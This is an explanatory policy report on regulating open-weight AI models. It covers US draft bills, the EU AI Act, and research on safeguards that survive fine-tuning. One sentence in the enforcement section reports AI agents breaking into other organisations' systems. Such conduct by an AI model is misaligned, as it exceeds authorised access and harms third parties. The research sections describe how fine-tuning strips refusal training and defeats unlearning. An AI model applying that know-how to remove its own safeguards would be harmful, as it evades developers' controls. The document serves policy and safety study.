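Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report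 it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would then have to persuade a court before blocking the model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a model harder than it is today. That is plausible if the Commerce Department can already restrict a model through export controls without going to court first. FRONTIER's July text has a similar clause, which would bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own process.

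All of these powers depend on someone recognising the danger in time. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that recent state and federal proposals assume someone can do this, without specifying what evidence would trigger a shutdown. FRONTIER only partly addresses this objection, because a final order must apply any methods the Secretary has published for judging the risk, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any.

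| Text | Who tests | Does a release need approval? | Who can block it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | The developer, with some outside help; licensed private assessors for very large developers | No | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER, Trahan's revision | Independent verification organisations | No | The government, if the model is dangerous |
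| SAFE draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards | The Commerce Secretary, if release seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Yes | The government, by withholding approval |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the laboratory may pay | No | The government, if it convinces a court of an imminent risk |

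### One developer under three bills

A hypothetical developer with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months wants to publish the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the model is at three times the compute threshold. The company qualifies as a large developer but is well short of being a very large one, so no licensed assessor examines its work. It has to judge the model against the risk thresholds in its own framework, have a third party check that judgement, and decide whether to release. It then posts its report and may upload the weights immediately. If the framework rules out the release and the company goes ahead, it risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the company wrote the framework itself, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary, and the annual audit might come months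 after the upload.

The framework would not be due until a year after enactment. Until then, the company would have to provide only the report, and it would have no risk assessment to include unless it had adopted a framework early.

Revenue matters more in this case than it should. If the same company had earned $40 million instead of $200 million, it would fall into the lowest tier and need no framework, despite having spent $2 billion. Developers that give their models away are more likely than others to spend heavily and earn little.

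SAFE would treat the company quite differently, assuming its thresholds cover a developer of this size. Government evaluators would test the model before the company's own staff could use it, and again the company could publish only a model that met federal standards. The result would depend heavily on which version they tested, because a model that passed as built might fail once somebody fine-tuned away its refusals. A standard that applied to the altered version would be much harder to meet, which is why critics say SAFE would end open release. If the company published within 18 months of enactment, most of these rules would not yet apply, and only an emergency order could stop the release.

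If MONITOR covers the company, the company could not lawfully publish the weights without government approval. The July FRONTIER text would instead let it publish unless the Secretary intervenes. Under MONITOR, a slow or understaffed regulator could therefore hold up the release without ever finding the model dangerous.

### Emergency orders after the upload

If the Secretary serves an order on this developer the day before it plans to publish, the order can be fully effective. The company controls the only set of weights, and uploading it would bring heavy fines and possibly prison. The company can keep the model on its own servers while it contests the order.

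The same order would achieve much less a day after publication. It could make the company take down its download page, stop hosting the model and withhold updates, but it would not delete the copies that other people had made. Those could number in the tens of thousands within days, as they did with GLM-5.3.

FRONTIER extends an order to any model made by altering the weights of the one it names, whether by fine-tuning, merging it with another model or compressing it. It also covers new models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This prevents a developer from lightly changing a suspended model and publishing it under another name.

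But under a separate clause of the bill, an order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. The phrase resembles the federal rule on injunctions, which courts generally do not apply to people acting independently. A hosting site that kept the developer's page up after receiving notice might be bound. An unaffiliated user who had downloaded the weights earlier and fine-tuned them probably would not be, even though the order nominally covers the resulting model. Someone who reposted the whole model under a new name without the developer's involvement, as one Hugging Face user did with GLM-5, probably would not be bound either.

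Even a broader clause would be hard to enforce, because the government would have to find each copy and identify its owner, and many owners would be abroad. The fines grow with each day of violation, but a developer that has taken down its page is no longer violating the order, even if many copies remain in use.

The government can still usefully suspend a closed model a month after release, but suspension has little effect on an open-weight model once the weights have been uploaded. It therefore matters when the government learns of a planned release. The July version of FRONTIER lets the developer publish its report at the moment of deployment. Unless an assessor, an employee or the company had warned the Commerce Department earlier, the Secretary might first learn of the model when its weights were already available to download.

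## What does EU law already require of open-weight models?

EU law already requires earlier notice of a model than the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a developer that trains a sufficiently powerful model to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, often before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce its dangers and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether the developer sells access to the model or gives the weights away. The developer does not need permission to publish the model.

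### Which models the Act covers

The Act's duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Giving a model away counts as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the first upload to a public repository places a model on the market. The provider is the developer that uploads it, wherever it is based, not the site that hosts it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

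A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines' working test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. That much compute typically trains a model with about a billion weights, so the test covers quite small models. GLM-5 used almost 70 times as much. Some models that fail the test still count as general-purpose, while a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not, however much compute was used to train it.

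Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source models from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

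Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence fails if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to seek separate permission. The European Commission does allow developers to verify who their users are and to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

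The exemption exists because an open release already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to secure. It ends when a model presents systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, because openness does not replace testing a model or reducing its dangers.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
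|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

### The 10²⁵ threshold and the duty to notify

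Article 51 classifies a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this test, a tenth of the threshold in S.2938 and FRONTIER. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas FRONTIER would only let officials raise its threshold.

GLM-5 reaches about two-thirds of the EU's training-compute threshold. A successor with the same initial training would cross it after about 3 × 10²⁴ more operations. The European Commission counts the compute a developer spends on fine-tuning and on generating private synthetic training data, including data it later discards. It does not count the compute used to train a larger model from which the new one learns. A developer can therefore copy skills from a stronger model and stay below the threshold.

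The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if it judges that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power could apply to a model like GLM-5.3, whose hacking skill comes from later training. However, under the guidelines, "most advanced" explicitly does not mean a fixed level of capability. The developer of an open-weight model several months behind the leaders could therefore argue that it is no longer among the most advanced, even if it is more dangerous than any model the Act covered a year earlier.

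Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission's guidelines say they should estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins, so the Commission may be notified of a model months before it exists.

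In the notice, the developer only has to give its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain how it arrived at the number. It does not have to describe the model's dangers, which it may not yet know, or say whether it plans to publish the weights.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model does not present systemic risk despite its compute. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Promising safeguards does not avoid the classification, because the guidelines treat safeguards as a way to meet the duties. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the developer. Article 52 sets no waiting period, so a developer that has notified the Commission does not need a reply before releasing the model.

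### Who decides whether to release?

Article 55 sets out the main safety duties for models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial attacks, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware that stores it from theft and misuse. The article does not set a level of danger above which a developer may not release a model.

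Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open. Signatories decide for themselves how much systemic risk is acceptable and, as CSET explains, release a model only when it meets their own standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the relevant measure as a "go/no-go" decision by the signatory. By the time of release, the signatory must give a report of its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

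The EU's system is therefore based on assessment and notification rather than licensing. A developer may publish a model if the AI Office takes no action, whereas under a licensing system it would have to wait for the authority's approval.

The Code places additional demands on developers that intend to publish weights. Their safeguards have to suit the way they release the model and be robust enough against attack, including by fine-tuning. The Code lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. It does not specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand, so a developer and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether refusal training that a user can easily remove is enough.

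Other parts of the Code are less demanding for open models. The duty to guard the weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them. It does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, so each strong open release relaxes the security expected of every weaker model. Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes exceptions when a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied or when no qualified evaluator is available.

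Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, was among the first signatories of the Code in August 2025. OpenAI, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which have all published some weights, were also among them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer was on that first list, and PPC Land reported that Meta would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

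### A laboratory outside Europe publishes a model

Suppose a laboratory outside Europe plans to train a model on 50 trillion tokens, with 100 billion weights active at a time. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training will take 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU threshold. The laboratory intends to publish the weights under a permissive licence on a site that Europeans can use.

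The laboratory should make this estimate before training and notify the Commission within two weeks. The open-source exemption does not apply above the threshold, so the laboratory needs an EU representative and full documentation as well as a copyright policy and a training summary. It has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, and protect the weights until it publishes them. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it has met these duties and the Commission has not intervened, it may upload the weights.

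The laboratory could instead try to stay outside the Act by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If a European company built the model into a product, that company would become the model's provider, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. It would take on a provider's duties for a model it did not train, which is a strong reason to choose a different model. The exclusion would do little to stop a private user in Europe from downloading the weights.

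If the laboratory ignores its duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, because 3 percent of its turnover is only €6 million. That is well below the cost of the training run, which would be around $30 million at the 2023 estimate of about $100 million for 10²⁶ operations.

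### A small firm fine-tunes it

A ten-person firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own documents, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The European Commission treats a firm that changes someone else's model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, about 170,000 times what the firm used. The firm would have to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach it.

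If the firm could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the cutoff would be a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The firm would still be far below that, so it has no provider duties for the model, although the Act's separate rules for AI systems may apply to the product it builds. A company that exceeded the cutoff would have to notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, but would have to document only its own changes.

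The one-third compute test spares ordinary users a lot of paperwork, but it measures danger poorly. Someone who strips out a model's refusals may use no more compute than a small firm adapting it for ordinary use. The underlying standard is whether a change significantly alters the model's systemic risk, and the Commission could argue that removing refusals does. But its *General FAQ* describes the one-third test as the point at which someone becomes a provider.

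A developer can also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold by modifying it, without becoming a provider. If one developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10²⁴ more, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. The second developer used only 22 percent as much compute as the first, so under the working test it is not a provider and does not have to notify anyone. Under FRONTIER, a developer in the equivalent position would probably have to publish a report.

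The Commission's reasoning puts some of the burden back on the original developer. It treats whoever makes a large alteration as a new provider because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how the alteration will change the risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of small alterations. Anyone publishing weights today can foresee that users will remove the model's refusals, so a serious assessment under Article 55 should include a version without them.

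### Monitoring and recall after publication

The European Commission expects a developer to assess and mitigate systemic risk from a model's main training run until people stop using it. Once the weights are public, the developer can report only the incidents it hears about. The Code suggests monitoring public forums and software repositories, which may reveal altered copies or boasts about misuse but is unlikely to expose a careful attacker who runs the model in private.

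Mitigation is limited too, because users don't have to install a corrected version. The guidelines call for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate" but don't explain what would be effective once the weights are public. In practice, providers have to do most of the mitigation before they release the weights.

The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93, which lets it require a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a structured dialogue usually comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

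Restricting or withdrawing published weights would mean closing the developer's download page. Recall is harder to interpret, because the Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and a developer can do none of these to copies on other people's computers. The guidelines list recall among the Commission's powers but do not explain how a developer would carry it out for downloaded copies. Article 93 addresses providers, so an order would not directly bind the small firm in the example or a user who reposts the model.

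The Commission's power to restrict a model would be much more effective before the weights are published. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If it can also restrict them at that stage, it can in effect veto an open release, provided it finds grounds and acts in time. This power to restrict before release is less certain, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. If the power applies only from that point, the weights will already be available to download when the Commission can first use it.

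The Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. They do not have to retrain these models if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In June 2026, EU member states gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but did not delay enforcement of these duties. The Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Article 52.

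One of the amendments may matter for open image models. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Because the ban concerns systems, which the Act distinguishes from models, it applies more clearly to someone who builds an undressing app from an open model than to the developer who published the weights.

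Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 recipients, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases".

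The best-known inquiries concern the conduct of AI agents, not the release of weights. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office questioned the two companies after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, and an open letter was urging it to go on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Fines could come long after a release. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

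The Commission has few people to check what developers tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The open letter criticizes the most demanding duties for depending on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. For example, the guidelines accept an honest estimate of compute with an error of up to 30 percent, so a developer could estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵. The developer would then not notify the Commission, which might learn of the model only after people had begun to download it.

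## Can safeguards be built that survive fine-tuning?

Researchers have built safeguards that survive some fine-tuning, but none that would reliably stop a determined attacker. In one of the strongest published experiments, small models initially trained without hazardous biology still had little knowledge of it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the subject. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that this much fine-tuning cost about $200.

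Researchers usually measure the tampering a safeguard withstood in tokens of training text or in steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares such results to the security ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but not that nobody can open it.

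A safeguard that resists fine-tuning raises the cost of misuse but doesn't make it impossible. At best, it could deter attackers who have less money than it takes to train a new model, since anyone with more could train one instead. Even if tampering is expensive, the protection lasts only until one capable team succeeds and reposts the altered weights.

### Why refusal training comes off cheaply

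Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline harmful requests, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing. The model still has the knowledge needed to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes what fine-tuning adds as a "wrapper" on top of abilities that remain intact. An attacker can therefore undo the refusal training without teaching the model anything new. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tampering tests.

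Other methods, known as unlearning, try to erase the dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues report that these methods have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading versions.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to harden a finished model by attacking it repeatedly during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, they used one that scrambles the model's internal processing of text on the subject. TAR then runs one training loop inside another:

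1. The inner loop takes the current model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, as an attacker would, to recover the hazardous knowledge.
2. The outer loop measures how well the attacked version handles hazardous text. It then adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks will achieve less, while keeping the model's ordinary abilities close to what they were.

The team ran the outer loop 750 times, varying the simulated attacks. In simplified notation, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

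a × average of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + b × L_keep(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and the average is over the different attacks. L_tamper is low when the attacked model's predictions of the next word in a hazardous text are highly uncertain. L_keep is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and processes it much as it did at the start. a and b set the balance between protection and usefulness. The team set b to 1 and a to 4 for biology and cybersecurity, or 3 for chemistry.

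Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the model after 64 more steps may not be feasible, so TAR approximates this by treating the attack's changes as a fixed amount added to the original weights. The choice of L_tamper also mattered a great deal. When it maximised the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Maximising the model's uncertainty instead eventually blocked the simulated attacks at every step.

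The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25 percent. The revised version of the paper gives averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, which ran for 500 steps by default:

| Subject | WMDP score with no defence | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Score on unrelated subjects, without and with TAR |
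|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR prevented fine-tuning from recovering most of the hazardous knowledge, but the model's scores on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

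### The re-evaluation and the replies

Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to process harmful questions as if they were random noise. RepNoise's developers had applied it to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and reported that the model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

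The Princeton researchers repeated the published attacks with the developers' own code, running each one five times with the training data in a different random order. At two of the attack settings, the worst RepNoise run produced a model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They ran three of the original TAR attacks for 1,000 steps each. The TAR paper had reported that two failed completely and one partly succeeded, but in the Princeton tests each raised the biology score above 60 percent in its best run.

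The developers' original figures fell within the range of the reruns, so there is no sign of misreporting. They had tested too little and averaged the results. In biology, 20 of the 28 attacks originally used to test TAR were variations on a single approach, so two attacks that largely broke the defence had little effect on the average. An attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, so the worst result is more informative than the average.

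Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data restored much of what the two defences had supposedly removed. Such data could not have taught the model the hazardous material, so the material was probably still there. TAR's side effects were also larger than its developers had reported. The model's score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent on school mathematics and from 54.7 to 21.1 percent on programming. It often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful request, and on one test the rate rose from 4.3 to 18.8 percent.

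On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced that they had found biology text in the training data meant to preserve their model's ordinary skills. They released a corrected model and asked evaluators to use it. Qi's team used it for most of its TAR results, including the side effects above. The correction did fix one weakness, which was that the earlier model's biology score rose above 45 percent when the evaluators merely changed the format of the questions.

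In August 2024, the TAR paper claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. Tamirisa and colleagues reduced this to hundreds in a February 2025 revision. They acknowledged that the defence still depended on which attacks it had been trained against, but argued that targeted training could fix such gaps and that progress was possible. Qi and colleagues didn't rule this out. They accepted that these defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and asked developers to specify which kinds of tampering their methods can withstand.

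### Leaving the knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for some of the models and filtered out documents related to biological threats for the others.

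The filter works in two stages. A program checks each document against a list of key terms and keeps the documents that contain fewer than two of them, about 92 percent. A small AI model then screens the rest for documents to discard. This second stage added an estimated 0.83 percent to the computing used for training. The strictest version of the filter skips the second stage and discards every document with two or more key terms, including some harmless science.

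The team then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by leading post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, though it quickly undid the competing defences. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas TAR and RepNoise had mostly concealed it. Filtering caused no measurable loss on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, although the team warned that standard tests might miss some effects.

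A filtered model can still use hazardous knowledge if somebody supplies it. On 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

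O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such documents could also read them without a model, which limits how much the model adds. That limit seems weaker for a novice who needs help understanding a paper. Tse and colleagues expect the problem to remain even after successful unlearning if a model is good at learning from text in its prompt.

Filtering also seems to work only for certain dangers. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them. A tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests does not depend on specific facts.

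Hacking would probably be harder to filter out than biology. It draws on the same knowledge of software that makes a model useful to programmers, and GLM-5.3 gained much of its hacking skill from practice after its initial training. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments did not cover cybersecurity.

The team also tried adding false biology documents to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess answers.

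### How much protection is 10,000 steps?

The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, so it cost far less than building a new model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

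O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble finding good training data. Their attack used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Collecting dangerous material would also require scarce expertise. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but an attacker would have to assemble the data only once. They add that researchers do not yet understand how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to its effectiveness.

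Comparing studies by number of training steps can also mislead, because the number of samples per step varies. Qi and colleagues used up to 64 text samples per step, so 1,000 steps covered as many as 64,000 samples. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 per step, or 160,000 samples over 10,000 steps. The O'Brien training therefore ran for ten times as many steps but used only two and a half times as many samples.

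It is unknown how the results carry over to larger models. Each fine-tuning step takes more compute as a model grows, but an attacker might need more steps or fewer. The forum post that gives the $200 estimate calls this a central question for the whole field, and its author knew of no rigorous study of it.

### Results from 2026

Newer reviews describe some promising ideas but no solution. The best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside teams test them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues described a growing number of techniques intended to make removing a safeguard nearly as expensive as retraining the model. They also mentioned research into safety limits that developers could verify mathematically, but nobody has demonstrated such limits on a model as large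 as today's leading ones. *Beyond the Binary* likewise calls built-in safeguards "early-stage and technically demanding".

Safeguards that survive fine-tuning may still not be enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that people who run their own copy of a model can often get around its safeguards more easily without changing the weights. It tested three models, including one whose developers had built safety into its initial training and one with a safeguard designed to make the model destroy itself if tampered with. The largest had 9 billion weights, while GLM-5.3 has more than 80 times as many.

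### Testing a model as if its safeguards will fail

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards can remove them itself and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to what it calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. To judge the marginal risk, OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

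In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training system, and set the budget in dollars rather than in steps or tokens.

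After extra training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The team then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser, and separately trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference. No version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools.

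OpenAI had judged o3 below High capability, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss-120b was too. The comparison with other open models probably made the release look somewhat riskier than it was, because the team did not fine-tune those models in the same way. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better than they did, with more data, better tools or further training on the material OpenAI had filtered out. Such tests show only the minimum an attacker could achieve, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks.

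The study also suggests that weak filtering may do little to limit what a model learns. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that halving. This is compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* results, since a model can still learn a subject from half of the available text.

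Such thorough tests were uncommon in 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested them with their safeguards removed, and noted that Meta generally did not publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Thinking Machines has since run similar tests on Inkling. A small developer might struggle to match OpenAI's budget, but it could hire outside testers or share the cost with other companies.

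OpenAI's results show what its own methods could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Later methods may get more, so a developer that relies on such a test should leave a margin between the measured result and the level it considers dangerous.

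## Could the law demand safeguards that do not yet exist?

A legislature can require something that no company yet knows how to make. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines technology forcing as mandating a standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that companies bear costs their products impose on others. For open weights, such a law might bar developers from publishing a powerful model after a set date unless its safeguards survived a specified amount of tampering.

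The law could also prescribe the method. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, distinguish performance standards, which require a result and let companies find the cheapest way to reach it, from technology standards, which require a particular method. A performance standard seems the better fit here because no method of protecting weights is clearly best.

### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

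In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year. The industry had made slow progress until then. The federal appeals court in Washington recounted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls.

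Congress knew that the target might prove impossible, so it added what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for one year, but only if the public interest required it, the company had tried in good faith, the technology was unavailable, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not suggest otherwise.

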